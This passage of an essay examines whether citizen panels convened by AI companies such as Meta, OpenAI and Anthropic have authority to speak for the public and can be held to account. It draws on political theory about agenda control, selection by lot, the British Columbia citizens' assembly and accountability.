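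Authorization at the start might not be enough either. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) criticizes the habit of treating public input into a model's rules like votes in an election. Citizens of a democracy can also respond to what a government does in office and withdraw their consent. The paper concludes that members of the public need a way to raise problems together after a company deploys a system.

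Companies routinely write rules for their products without public authorization, as a bakery does with its recipes, and the defender might argue that AI companies may do the same. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that the moral case for handing over a decision is stronger when it harms or benefits third parties, when the people affected cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. A chatbot's tone hardly qualifies, because an unhappy user can change it. Their examples of decisions that do qualify include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release and major changes to models on which many people have come to depend emotionally.

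### How a company controls the agenda

An argument about a panel's power can also miss the power that a company exercises through the panel. Bachrach and Baratz complained that researchers studied power only where people were openly making decisions. In a 1962 article, "Two Faces of Power", and again the following year, they drew attention to what happens before a decision. They used the term "nondecision-making" for restricting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. The disputes most awkward for those in charge then never come up for a decision, so their power over the outcome goes unnoticed.

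With a public input body, this can begin with the choice of question. Meta lists the guiding questions of its forums, and one from 2024 was how AI agents should provide proactive, personalized experiences to users. A participant who thought agents should not do this at all would have had to reject the question. The Industry-Wide Forum asked how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. Someone could answer "nowhere", but the wording does not encourage it. Neither list of guiding questions includes anything like whether a company should delay its agents by a year, or spend less on them and more on safety.

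OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the participants' feedback. Their answers did not necessarily account for wider social factors, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion, and OpenAI gives this as a reason why more consequential changes to the Model Spec need further deliberation and expert input. The caution is sensible, but OpenAI had designed the task, and the narrowness of its own questions became a reason to give the answers less weight.

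Then someone prepares the briefing and chooses the experts. Meta describes the education in its forums as objective and unbiased. Between discussions, a panel of what it calls industry experts clarifies contested issues, presents new tradeoffs and corrects misinformation. Someone must decide which claims count as misinformation and which tradeoffs are worth mentioning. Outside reviewers can correct a slanted briefing, but others have already chosen the question it addresses.

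Control over the agenda also makes it harder to measure a panel's influence. Bachrach and Baratz borrow the "rule of anticipated reactions" from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. If a president sends Congress only bills it is likely to accept, his perfect record does not prove that he has power over Congress. Similarly, if a company asks a panel only questions to which it could accept any answer, it can adopt every recommendation and give up very little. A high adoption rate is weak evidence of influence unless outsiders also know what the company decided not to ask.

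It would be unfair to conclude from this that companies deliberately hide issues from their panels. In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) criticized the concept of nondecisions because it does not separate issues that someone covertly suppresses from issues that drop out through a more general bias. Such a bias can arise because a forum lasts only a few days and people who work on products naturally think of questions about products. Debnam also argued that ordinary analysis of decisions could do everything the concept demands. That seems true here, since particular people decide a forum's topic. We would learn much more from a list of the topics that Meta considered and rejected, with reasons, than from speculation about its motives.

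A public mandate would not by itself give a panel control over its options or briefings. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would choose three constitutions for AI models from finished texts written by others. Developers would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. Experts from government and industry would compile the material for three months of briefings, and a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would probably vet it. But members of the public could submit their own constitution if they collected 100,000 signatures. Meta's description of how it sets a forum's agenda mentions no such route for outsiders.

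### Why it matters that governments are elected

Governments set the questions for most citizens' assemblies, but there are reasons to hold companies to a stricter standard. Voters choose governments and can remove them, and other elected politicians can sometimes force a question onto the agenda. *Gatekeepers or Guardians* recounts how an independent member of parliament brought abortion before an Irish citizens' assembly by making it a condition for supporting a minority government. A large shareholder might extract a similar concession from a company, but would have no duty to do so for its users. According to Mehr Demokratie, an assembly also gains legitimacy from the parliamentary resolution that establishes it.

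Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, applies the contrast to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman had said that the world should accept some bad things in return for the benefits of AI and for people having agency. "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice," Austin replied. Austin is just as critical of the US government, arguing that its officials have been making AI policy with a few executives in private meetings. An election gives officials the right to set the question and voters a way to punish them for it, but it does not make officials consult the public.

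The political theorist Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly that is independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. That would prevent companies and governments from choosing questions that suit them. But someone would still have to convene the assembly and write its remit, and it would be reasonable to ask where they got the authority to do so.

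### Three uses of the same report

Suppose a company asks 500 adults in India and the United States when its chatbot may argue with users about politics. After a weekend of discussion, 70 percent recommend that the chatbot do so only if the user asks. The organizer sends the company a report.

If the company shelves the panel's advice, the panel has affected nobody except its participants and needs no mandate from the public. The company needed the participants' informed consent, and it owes them whatever it promised, such as an explanation. If it later advertises that it consulted the public about political speech, the advertisement is misleading, but the panel is not at fault.

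Or the company might have promised, before the panel met, to adopt the recommendation by default unless a named committee rejected it on published grounds. This is L2, and it means that 500 people have largely written a rule for everyone who uses the chatbot, including people in countries that had no seats. They need a grant of authority from someone entitled to give it, with limits that users can read. Their recommendation also has to be precise enough to settle, for instance, whether the chatbot "argues about politics" when it corrects a user who has the wrong date for an election. And users need someone who will answer for the rule and can reopen it if it works badly. The company can lend the panel only its own authority over the product, because users never authorized the company to act in their name.

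In the last version, the company made no promise but liked the recommendation and adopted it. A year later, a user in Kenya complains that the chatbot let a false claim about an election pass without comment. The company replies that the public decided this. That would be true only if the company had asked the panel about false claims, included Kenyans among the people the panel spoke for, and obtained those people's authority to settle the matter. The company can truthfully say that 500 people in two other countries recommended something similar, and explain why it agreed with them. It would then have to defend the rule on its merits.

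The participants would have done the same work in all of these situations, and they could not have known what would happen to it unless the company had made its promise beforehand. A company could tell them by publishing, before the panel meets, what it may later claim based on their report.

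## Who has authorized the participants to speak for the public?

A company that tells its users "the public chose this rule" needs participants who got their authority from the public. Brown identifies three established ways that democracies grant such authority.

### Election, appointment and expertise

According to Brown, representatives can be authorized by being elected, appointed by elected officials (for example, to a court or an advisory board) or certified by a professional association. He notes that those who claim to represent future generations, nonhumans or people in other countries often rely on such certification.

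In Brown's view, citizen panels have no authority to act for others by any of these routes. The public could elect a panel, but the winners would be an elite of sorts, and the purpose of a panel is to hear from ordinary citizens. Appointment comes closer, because legislatures in Denmark and the Netherlands have sponsored citizen panels and arguably delegated some of their public authority to them. But when Brown was writing, legislatures had authorized such panels only to give advice. Certification hardly fits, because organizers look for people with no special knowledge of the subject.

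Company panels are further from all three. Companies and organizers, rather than legislatures or ministers, set up the processes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have used. Outside experts checked some of the briefings. That is a reason to trust those briefings, but it doesn't give the participants a right to speak for anyone else.

Brown does grant participants "lay authority", the authority to contribute to a discussion from their own experience, insight or emotion. A hypothetical nurse from Lagos at Meta's 2024 forum on AI agents could explain what would go wrong if an agent rearranged her patients' appointments, and Meta's engineers would have little basis for disputing her account. Companies hold panels partly because they lack this authority. But hers extends only to her own experience. She would be guessing if she said that other Nigerians would accept such an agent, and they never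 asked her to give Meta permission on their behalf.

### Does a lottery authorize anyone?

Selection by lot might be a fourth route. Brown takes it seriously because every republican constitution from ancient Rome to Renaissance Italy gave lot some role, and because a random draw is impersonal and looks scientific. He writes that random selection offers a "symbolic form of public authorization" to the extent that people accept science as a public kind of authority. A fair draw is a good reason to trust the sample, since nobody picked the participants for their opinions, but the authorization seems only symbolic because the people outside the draw have not granted anything. Meta could not claim even symbolic authorization for its 2023 forum, because YouGov recruited from people who had volunteered for its online panels.

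In *The Principles of Representative Government*, Manin (1997) argues that selection by lot disappeared suddenly from politics in the eighteenth century because the English, American and French revolutionaries all believed that legitimate authority comes from the consent of the people who live under it. He thought lotteries were still practical. England and Wales had only about 280,000 voters in 1754, so officials could have drawn lots in small districts and then again among the winners. Even the small towns of New England, whose public business was fairly simple, elected their officers. Voters in an election consent twice, once to the method and again to the particular person who wins. People can also consent to a lottery as a method, but nobody chooses who wins, and those it selects "are not put in power by anyone". Manin concedes that agreement to use a lottery would give them some legitimacy,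 but he calls it only indirect.

Florence once combined voting with random selection. Names that received more than a set number of votes went into bags, and the city drew its officeholders from the bags at random, so voters had approved each officeholder individually. This would be hard to copy for a panel of strangers, because voters would need to know something about thousands of possible participants.

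Landemore (2020), in *Open Democracy*, argues against consent as the standard for legitimacy. At best, a majority of citizens vote for the people who govern them, and she asks how the consent of some can become authorization by all. If everyone had to consent, no government would be legitimate. Imagining that everyone once agreed to the rules doesn't solve the problem, because there is no historical evidence of a unanimous agreement, and people could also have agreed to a hereditary monarchy. Landemore therefore ties democratic legitimacy to authorization by a majority of the people represented, together with some substantive conditions.

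By that standard, a majority could authorize the lottery itself. Citizens might vote to let an assembly chosen by lot settle certain kinds of questions, and its members would then have authority even over people who voted against the idea, as elected legislators do. This seems to me a good answer to the claim that a lottery can never lead to legitimate authority. It is a weaker answer to Manin, who already allowed that people can consent to the method. He also argues that each election renews the public's consent and makes voters feel some commitment to the people they chose. A single vote to set up a lottery would do less of that, especially for citizens who were children when it took place.

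Landemore's reply also gives current company panels little support, because no majority has authorized any of their lotteries. She calls representatives democratic if everyone had an equal and open chance to take the position, legitimate if they have proper authorization, and good if they serve the interests of the represented. She says that small deliberating groups chosen by lot may have democratic credentials and still lack legitimacy. So even a leading advocate of government by lottery does not think the draw authorizes the people it selects.

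Company panels also have weak democratic credentials. Landemore relies on frequent rotation to make power equally accessible over time, but a German adult who missed Meta's 2023 forum had no reason to expect another chance. Brown adds that even a perfect random draw gives people only an equal chance of being chosen. Someone who isn't drawn cannot take part, even if they have a strong interest in the subject.

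Landemore uses a looser definition of representation, which she takes from the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld. Under this definition, someone represents a group if the relevant audience accepts them as standing in for the group to perform some function. Participants may well pass this test when their function is to tell a company what a cross-section of people think, since the company is the audience and accepts them. But if their function is to decide on the public's behalf, the company's acceptance matters much less. As an example of an absurd claim to represent others, Landemore describes a person who goes to the United Nations to represent Botswana with only her mother's assent.

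Supporters of deliberative polls connect a sample with the public in another way. James Fishkin, who invented the method, describes such a poll as a model of what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider the question. Brown worries that if the model is accurate, people would have no reason to deliberate for themselves, because a sample would already have done it for them. Even an accurate model wouldn't remove the need for the public's actual consent. A surgeon may know that nearly all her patients agree to a certain operation once they understand it, but she still has to ask the next one. Landemore makes the same objection to political theories based on hypothetical consent, which she says isn't consent.

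### What British Columbia did

The legislature of British Columbia, Canada, agreed unanimously in 2003 to set up a citizens' assembly on the province's voting system. Organizers drew names from the voter roll, then held another draw among those willing to serve to choose one man and one woman from each of the 79 electoral districts. They later added two Indigenous members. The members spent most of 2004 learning about electoral systems, holding public hearings and deliberating. They recommended a form of the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates and each district elects several of them.

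The government had promised beforehand to put any proposal for a new system to a referendum. To pass, the proposal needed 60 percent of the vote across the province and a majority in at least 60 percent of the districts. In May 2005 it won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7 percent of the total vote, so the province kept its old system.

In *Citizen representatives*, a chapter in a book about this assembly, Warren (2008) uses the title phrase to mean lay citizens who represent other citizens. He contrasts them with citizens who take part directly in a decision, for example by voting in a referendum, and represent only themselves. Warren thought that citizen representatives were increasingly common but that democratic theorists had hardly begun to study them.

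The legislature gave the members in British Columbia their authority, as in Brown's second route, and the lottery only determined who would receive it. The legislature could do this because it already had the power to change the electoral law. It limited the members' authority by letting them write a proposal but not put it into force. Voters then judged the proposal, which supplied much of the direct consent that Manin finds missing from a lottery.

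The result also shows that whoever sets the terms of authorization has considerable power. Most voters supported the proposal, so it would have passed under a simple majority rule. The politicians who chose the higher threshold had all won their seats under the old system. There are respectable reasons to require more than a bare majority for such a change, but the assembly had no control over the threshold that decided the outcome.

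### The same chain in a company

A company's panel can have a chain of authority with almost as many links. Ovadya and colleagues use a corporate finance committee to explain what they call a scope of authority, the powers a body has and the matters it may decide. The committee gets its powers from the company's charter, bylaws and board resolutions, and the law limits them. A public input body could get its powers in much the same way.

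| Link | British Columbia | A typical company panel |
|---|---|---|
| Original source | Voters elect the legislature | Shareholders usually elect the board |
| Grant | The legislature sets the remit | The board leaves it to managers, who agree a remit with an organizer |
| Selection | A lottery from the voter roll | The organizer or a polling firm recruits a sample |
| Work | Members write one proposal | Participants rate proposals or answer questions |
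| Approval | A referendum | The company's staff |

If the participants are supposed to act for the company, they have all the authority they need, just as a consultant hired to study its customers would. But the public appears in the right-hand column only as a pool that somebody samples.

A company can give a panel only the authority it has itself, which is mostly control over its own product. It could let a panel decide how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, or whether the chatbot should keep a record of past conversations, and within the law the panel's decision would be as valid as one by the head of product. But the company can't give away a right that belongs to its users. European data-protection law, for example, sometimes requires a company to get consent from each person whose data it uses. Even if 90 percent of a panel wanted chatbots to remember past conversations,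 the company would not have consent from any of its other users.

Users do not authorize a company to speak for them by accepting its terms of service. They accept the terms as customers, in return for access to a service. In doing so, they agree to follow the company's rules and usually accept that the company may change those rules later.

A company could add a clause to its terms of service by which users accept a certain panel as their representative on certain rules. This would at least name the representative and limit its authority, and no present arrangement does both. But few people read terms of service, and anyone who objected would have to give up the product. People who never use the product would not have accepted the clause, though a chatbot's answers may affect them through their doctor, employer or neighbors. A separate vote among users on whether to create the panel would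 be much better evidence of authorization, because a user could vote no and keep the account, but it would still leave out non-users.

The participants' own consent does not authorize them to speak for the public. When they join, they agree to give some of their time and to let researchers use their answers, and each participant can agree to this only for herself. Recruiting a thousand people makes the sample more informative about everyone else, but it does not give researchers permission from anyone outside the sample.

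### Which public could give its authority?

Landemore's standard requires a majority of the people represented, so someone first has to define that group. In British Columbia, the voter roll defined it. Ovadya and colleagues describe a democratic process as one that takes a remit and a constituent population as inputs and produces a decision. Participants therefore join too late to choose their own constituency, and so far the companies have generally chosen it. Anthropic and its partner chose US adults, OpenAI chose people in 19 countries who could read English, and Meta chose the residents of a few countries.

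These groups differ in whether they could ever authorize anyone. US adults already elect a legislature that could commission an assembly in their name, but not in the name of people in other countries who use Anthropic's models. English readers in 19 countries share no legislature, voter roll or court. Nobody could organize a vote among them, and few would think of themselves as a group. Meta's forums are in between. Because Stanford treats each national sample in the 2023 forum as a separate deliberation, the German parliament could in principle have commissioned the German one without asking anyone in Brazil. OpenAI's pooled sample has no such natural sponsor.

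A maxim that medieval lawyers took from Roman private law offers a different way to draw the boundary: what touches all should be considered and approved by all. Manin recounts that Edward I invoked it when he summoned the English Parliament in 1295. Applied to a widely used chatbot, the maxim would include users in every country where the company sells it, and probably teachers who grade essays written with its help. That fairly describes who has an interest in the rules, but it is of little practical help because no institution could collect the approval of such a group. Somebody also has to decide who is affected, as the king did in 1295 and the companies now do for their panels.

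The legal scholar Gilad Abiri has used the phrase "political community deficit" in two ways. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) first applies it to AI systems themselves. A judge has authority partly because she belongs to the community that her judgments help to shape and can argue with it about its values. An AI system cannot belong to a human community in this way, so Abiri thinks it would have the deficit even if a democratic government ran it. He then extends the criticism to Anthropic, which developed its models' written principles through an internal process and addressed them to humanity in general rather than to any identifiable political community. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) uses the phrase to mean that no democratic body has the right to decide which principles AI systems should follow.

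The later definition matters more for participants, who can already argue about values but lack a body that could commission them to speak for the public. Abiri sees the same lack in Meta's Oversight Board, whose authority comes from the company's priorities and not from the consent of a self-governing community. The Board can overrule Meta on individual posts, so a body can have considerable power over a company without a mandate from the public.

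Abiri seems less strict about the public exercise that Anthropic ran in 2023. He calls the resulting list of principles "democratically formed" and uses it to argue that democratic input works. The list overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half, so the exercise shows that asking the public can change the answer. The public's principles were also better evidence of what Americans wanted. But no democratic body had authorized the Americans who took part, so by Abiri's own definition their principles had the same deficit as Anthropic's.

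Ovadya and colleagues answer a more general version of this criticism, that governments should simply regulate and companies should leave democracy alone. They agree that government action is crucial but think it is not enough. Companies are closer to the information that a decision requires and can act faster than a legislature. If governments alone could make decisions about AI legitimate, legitimate decisions would depend on the slowest actor in each country. Companies, their products and the risks cross borders, so no single government has jurisdiction over all of them. Some governments are also less democratic than a well-run panel would be.

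The point about speed is a good reason for a company to consult people before a law exists, but it does not show that those people have a mandate. A neighbor may break down the door of a burning house while the owner is away, but the emergency does not make her the owner's agent, and she should expect to explain herself when he returns. As for borders, no government can authorize a panel to speak for a chatbot's users worldwide, but neither can the company, and a government can at least authorize one to speak for its own citizens.

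The argument about undemocratic governments is more troublesome for Abiri. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends that public authorship of AI rules take place where a political community already makes its laws, such as in statutes or agency rules. That is sensible for Germany, but Meta's 2024 forum included people from Saudi Arabia, where the king appoints the national consultative assembly. Authorization from that government would formally satisfy the recommendation without giving ordinary Saudis any more say. A company forum may have been one of their few chances to discuss such rules with other citizens and have someone record the result. It could not make them representatives of the Saudi public, but I would still prefer it to a mandate from the king.

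The two positions are easier to combine in countries with working legislatures. A parliament could approve the assembly's remit and how its members are selected, a company could pay for the assembly and provide information, and the participants would speak for that country alone. Several parliaments could do this at once with the same questions, but they would probably get different answers. Someone would then have to decide whether a chatbot should behave differently in each country, and no national assembly could decide that for the others.

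### Could people authorize a panel without voting?

Elections and legislatures may be the wrong place to look for authorization if the people affected live in many countries. In *The Democratic Legitimacy of Self-Appointed Representatives* (2012), the political theorist Laura Montanaro argues that advocacy groups and others who claim to represent people who never elected them can be democratically legitimate if those people have other ways to authorize them and hold them to account. People might do this by joining an organization, for example, or by publicly endorsing what it says in their name. Montanaro also distinguishes the people whose interests are at stake from those who authorize the representative, since an organization may claim to speak for the poor of one continent while depending on donors from another.

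Her account explains some familiar cases. A trade union can speak for workers in negotiations without a national election, because workers join it, pay dues and can leave. If thousands of people with a disease have joined a patients' association, it has a better claim to speak for them than a celebrity who merely feels strongly about the disease. Both groups last long enough for people to learn their positions and decide whether to support them.

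A company panel does badly on the same test. Participants meet for a weekend, or answer questions alone at home, and then the panel ends. Other people cannot join, and they usually hear about the panel only when the results appear, when there is nobody left to endorse or disown. The company commissions the panel, pays for it and receives the report, so in Montanaro's terms the company authorizes it, while the interests at stake are mostly other people's. Whoever presents the results as the voice of the public is the self-appointed representative and should be asked for proof of authorization.

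A company could obtain the kind of authorization Montanaro describes, though it would take longer than a weekend. Before a panel on medical chatbots, the company could publish the draft remit and ask patients' associations in each country to put it to their members. The associations could propose changes, endorse the panel or refuse any involvement, and the company would publish their answers in full. An endorsement would be meaningful only if a refusal could stop the company from saying that the panel spoke for patients. Even then, the panel would be authorized only by the members who took part in the decision, and not by people with the same disease who had never joined an association or who lived in a country without one.

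## Can participants who were never elected be held to account?

If patients' associations endorsed a panel on medical chatbots and its advice then harmed patients, the associations could withdraw their endorsement, but the participants would already have gone home. It is unclear whether anyone could or should make the participants explain themselves.

### Explaining oneself and facing consequences

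Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organization whose conduct is in question. The forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

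Bovens defined accountability narrowly because he thought the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". By his definition, publishing documents does not make anyone accountable, since no particular forum has to examine them. Consultation does not either, because it supplies ideas before a decision, while accountability concerns what someone has already done. So convening a panel makes neither the company nor the panel's members accountable.

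Scholars disagree about the last element. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks there must also be a possibility of sanctions, even if the forum never imposes any, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. But he prefers the word "consequences", since an ombudsman often gets people redress without any power to punish. Bad publicity or a veto of the actor's decision can be a consequence. A body other than the forum may impose the consequences, as when auditors expose waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

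Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies Bovens's conditions to six ways of governing AI. Rost rates one of them, the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use machine learning, "strong" for accountability. The agency reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, advisory committees discuss it, and the agency can order a recall. The ratings are one analyst's judgments, but the example shows what a working forum looks like. Nobody has comparable powers over the members of a company's panel.

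The political scientist Jane Mansbridge uses "accountability" in an older sense, that of giving an account. In *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins* (2005), she calls a one-way explanation "narrative accountability". In "deliberative accountability", both sides ask questions and respond. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her example of purely narrative accountability is the written opinions of the US Supreme Court. The justices explain their decision at length, but the losing side cannot cross-examine them.

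Sanctions can occur without explanations, and vice versa. A company might leave a participant out of its next panel without asking why she voted as she did. Another participant might publish a careful defense of her vote that nobody has the power to act on. Neither case satisfies Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires both, although the second participant's defense is still useful to the public.

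### Brown's argument that panel members answer to nobody

Brown holds that members of a citizen panel, considered apart from other institutions, are not accountable to constituents, organizers or anyone else. He writes that organizers could reward or punish members afterwards, but that without a popular election the public would still not be holding the members to account.

Brown's claim seems right only if "the public" means voters acting directly. Brown also says that accountability should not be limited to voting, and that public officials are now held to account mainly through criminal law and rules on transparency and access to information. Bovens mentions Edith Cresson, a European commissioner who faced a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice after allegations of nepotism and corruption. Governments appoint commissioners, so voters could neither choose nor remove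 her. If courts can hold an unelected commissioner to account under public law, they could do the same to a panel member.

Brown also argues that accountability makes sense mainly for actions people take on behalf of others, and that panel members do not act on anyone's behalf. This is largely correct for advice that a company may ignore, but less so for a recommendation that takes effect by default. People also have to answer for things they do when they represent nobody, such as running a red light.

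He then draws on Pitkin's point that people can be held accountable for what they have done, but not for who they are. Organizers often want participants because of who they are, and Pitkin thought that representation by resemblance left "no room for representation as accountability" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The job and city of the hypothetical nurse from Lagos may be why her presence at Meta's forum on AI agents is valuable, but it would be absurd to call her to account for either.

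But once on the panel, a nurse also makes choices she could answer for. She decides whether to read the briefing, whether to describe her ward truthfully, and how to vote. Brown partly accepts this, allowing that such representatives can answer for presenting the perspective they promised when they were selected. Someone who only pretended to be a nurse to get a seat has clearly broken that promise.

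A real nurse who changes her mind is a harder case. Perhaps she arrives opposed to letting an agent rearrange appointments, hears from a patient who missed two operations because of clerical errors, and votes in favor. Other nurses might feel that she let them down. But if they could punish her for it, she would have had a reason not to listen to the patient, and listening is much of the purpose of deliberation. Brown's distinction therefore allows participants to be held to account for their honesty and effort, but there is good reason not to hold them to account for their opinions.

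Brown finds one kind of accountability inside the panel. Members have to defend their arguments to one another, which he thinks may teach them to explain their views on controversial subjects. Under Bovens's definition, the small group is a forum that can question a speaker and decide whether she makes sense. The consequences are mild, since a speaker with a bad argument merely fails to persuade people. The obligation to justify one's views is also weak, because in a deliberative poll each member fills in the final questionnaire alone and never has to reconcile her answers with what she said the day before.

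The other participants are also mostly not the people to whom a panel member should answer. Brown writes that representatives arguably owe an account to their "moral constituents", such as people in other countries, disadvantaged groups and future generations whom a decision significantly affects. A panel on chatbots might include a few people from such groups, but a member's explanation to the seven others at her virtual table doesn't reach anyone else.

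### How well do elections do it?

Critics of elections can reply that elected officials rarely meet Bovens's standard either. Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher at Rutgers University, wants to replace elected legislatures with people chosen by lot, which he calls lottocracy. In *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* (2021), he observes that modern policymaking is extremely complicated and that voters are "rationally ignorant", because learning about policy takes a lot of time and one vote almost never changes a result. Their ignorance shields officials from scrutiny, which makes it easy for powerful interests to capture them. In a Rutgers interview, *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature*, he says that policies on defense, the environment and health care are often the ones the relevant industries want.

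Guerrero's best premise is that the threat of dismissal disciplines an official only if voters can tell whether she has done well. Voters who do not know whether their representative improved the water supply cannot reward or punish her for it.

According to Greene's (2026) review, Alexander Guerrero's book *Lottocracy* proposes twenty legislatures, each with 450 members chosen by lot who would handle one subject and serve for three years. Guerrero separates political accountability from moral accountability, and thinks the political kind has little value by itself. He considers the moral kind valuable, but thinks people chosen by lot can be just as morally accountable as elected politicians. He compares them to the few unhurt survivors of a plane crash, who suddenly have to use their judgment on behalf of everyone else who is stranded. They do not owe their position to anyone, so they are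 free to do what seems best.

Mansbridge keeps elections but thinks people expect too much from sanctions. Voters can instead choose a representative who already shares their goals, and then mostly leave her alone. Mansbridge calls this "gyroscopic" representation because the representative sets her own direction. Her strongest premise is that good motives, if voters can recognize them beforehand, achieve more than supervision afterwards. In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2008), she adds that this approach is most efficient when representatives face unpredictable decisions, need to act flexibly and are hard to monitor.

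Much of that describes a panel on AI, but such a panel would struggle to meet Mansbridge's conditions. Voters need good information about a candidate's motives, and the candidate needs a reputation for honesty and competence that voters can verify. A lottery deliberately ignores both motives and reputation. Voters must also be able to remove a representative fairly easily, and Mansbridge wants some monitoring and sanctions in the background to keep a system based on good motives from breaking down. The public can neither choose nor remove the members of a company's panel. Her model would fit a panel much better if the company handpicked members whose views it already knew and liked, because it would have little need to supervise people who already wanted what it wanted.

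Landemore relies more on openness and rotation. A profile of her, *The political scientist Hélène Landemore asks, If government is for the people*, describes a system in which people chosen by lot would govern and others could send them feedback through crowdsourcing. Members would serve for a fixed period and then return to their normal lives. Rotation is attractive because they have no political career to protect and will soon live under the rules they have made. Feedback also lets outsiders object while an assembly can still change its decision.

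Rotation does less to make a company's panel accountable. A participant lives under the rules afterward only if she uses the product or deals with people who do. Most outsiders will never serve. Even for Guerrero's system, which would need thousands of new legislators every year, Greene reports an estimate that a person would have only about a 12 percent chance of ever serving.

### What ignorant voters can still control

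Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, accept that lotteries have an obvious appeal when a small economic elite seems to run elected governments, but they doubt that lotteries would improve government as supporters hope. They worry, among other things, that citizens would have even less reason to follow politics if they no longer chose the legislators. Guerrero's case for lotteries starts from the problem that voters pay too little attention to politics, and lotteries could make that problem worse.

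Landa and Pevnick (2022), in a chapter draft titled *The Epistemic Appeal of Representative Democracy*, define representative democracy partly by regular elections that allow opposition parties. These parties are important because they spare voters from having to monitor a government by themselves. An opposition party wants to replace the government, so it has a reason to tell voters about failures such as problems with the water supply. Mansbridge, despite her doubts about elections, says that campaigns bring out information the other side would like to hide. Greene draws on John Stuart Mill, who wanted parliament to have a rallying point for organized opposition, and she finds no place for one in Guerrero's design.

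Political theorists Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati defend elections in *The Lottocratic Mentality*. A review of Guerrero's book in the Boston Review quotes their argument that voters, by choosing some programs and parties over others, "shape the political/ideological space" in which representatives must work until the next election. Their strongest premise is that voters can control the general direction of policy without understanding its details. For example, many people know which party wants higher tariffs, though few could explain how a tariff affects the currency.

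Guerrero answers that wealthy people influence how everyone else votes, for instance through the media. The Boston Review finds this unconvincing as an argument for lotteries, because the same people could influence members chosen by lot. They could win over the experts who brief the members, offer members well-paid jobs after their terms end, or overload the agenda. An industry that feared strict water-quality rules, for example, might submit dozens of proposals on other subjects.

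Guerrero seems right that elections provide less accountability than people usually assume. But Zakaras (2010), in *Lot and Democratic Representation*, is also right that the power to remove governing elites from office makes them somewhat accountable, and a lottery gives outsiders no such power. Guerrero's appeal to moral accountability does not make up for this lack. Greene objects that political accountability often encourages moral accountability, and most people do explain their decisions more carefully to someone who can penalize them for a poor explanation.

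Some of this debate matters less for a company's panel, which does not replace a legislature. Meta's forum, for example, did not make Germans lose interest in their elections. But Lafont and Urbinati's argument still applies fully. A person who wants more cautious chatbots cannot support a slate of participants who favor caution, and there is no opposition to expose a panel's mistakes.

### Substitutes for losing an election

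Several other arrangements could partly replace the threat of being voted out. They differ a good deal in who could use them and what would happen once they were used.

Publishing reasons is the easiest form of accountability to arrange. Brown notes that most of the panels he studied write a report, often with room for a minority view, while deliberative polls only survey their participants. Journalists, users and experts can criticize a written argument, and the company can set the recommendation aside if the argument fails. A finding that 70 percent of people were in favor is much harder to criticize, because the participants may have had dozens of different reasons and no one has to defend any of them. A bad argument mainly discredits the recommendation, though the panelists who wrote it may be embarrassed if anyone knows who they are.

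Open sessions would let reporters and campaigners see whether a moderator was steering the discussion, and complain to the organizer while there was still time to correct it. But Mansbridge thinks that negotiators need to say things in private that their own side would resent, and that people who work in public are tempted to grandstand. A participant who wants to talk about her depression in a discussion of chatbots that offer emotional support has an even better reason to want privacy. Mansbridge recommends publishing the facts and reasons behind a decision but not always the negotiations. A panel could follow that advice by letting the public watch its sessions with experts and keeping its small-group discussions closed.

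Conflict-of-interest rules need someone to enforce them. An organizer could ask candidates whether they work for the commissioning company or a competitor, or own shares in either, and exclude anyone who does. If it discovered a tie later, it could discard that person's vote and publish the correction. But an organizer that depends on the company for its next contract has its own conflict of interest, so an outside official would be a better enforcer. For members who serve for years, the rules should also cover later employment, since a job offer can be a delayed bribe. A ban would be reasonable for them but excessive for someone who served for one weekend.

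Removal for misconduct is closest to losing an election, because the member loses her seat. It can work only for a fairly short list of offenses, such as taking bribes, lying about one's identity, abusing other members or failing to turn up. If "misconduct" included bad judgment, whoever applied the rule could expel people for their opinions. Whoever applies the rule should therefore not work for the company. In Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane's typology, as described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, superiors who can remove subordinates, narrow their tasks and adjust their pay exercise "hierarchical accountability". A company with those powers over its panel could hold participants to account very effectively, but they would answer to the company.

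Rotation is not really accountability in Bovens's sense, because it happens automatically and removes good and bad members on the same day. It does limit how long a bad member can do harm and how much time lobbyists have to get to know her. But a member who can never return has no future seat to lose. Mansbridge similarly objects to term limits on elected representatives because they prevent voters from keeping someone who is doing well.

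Reporting back to the public has more promise, particularly if outsiders can demand it. Mansbridge suggests that citizens who collect enough signatures should be able to force a public hearing where the officials responsible for an unpopular policy answer questions. She also proposes that signatures could trigger an assembly, chosen by lot, to consider the subject. She had governments in mind, but the proposals could be combined for a company's panel. Users could petition for a hearing at which some of the members explained the recommendation, and if the explanation was poor, a fresh panel would reconsider it.

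This would satisfy most of Bovens's definition. A specific forum would ask questions and pass judgment, and its power to block or amend a decision would count as a consequence under his definition. Nobody would need to punish a participant for an honest mistake. Appeal courts already treat jurors in roughly this way. But the company would have to agree to the procedure, and without a prior commitment it could refuse to reopen any decision.

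### A survey respondent, a weekend participant and a standing member

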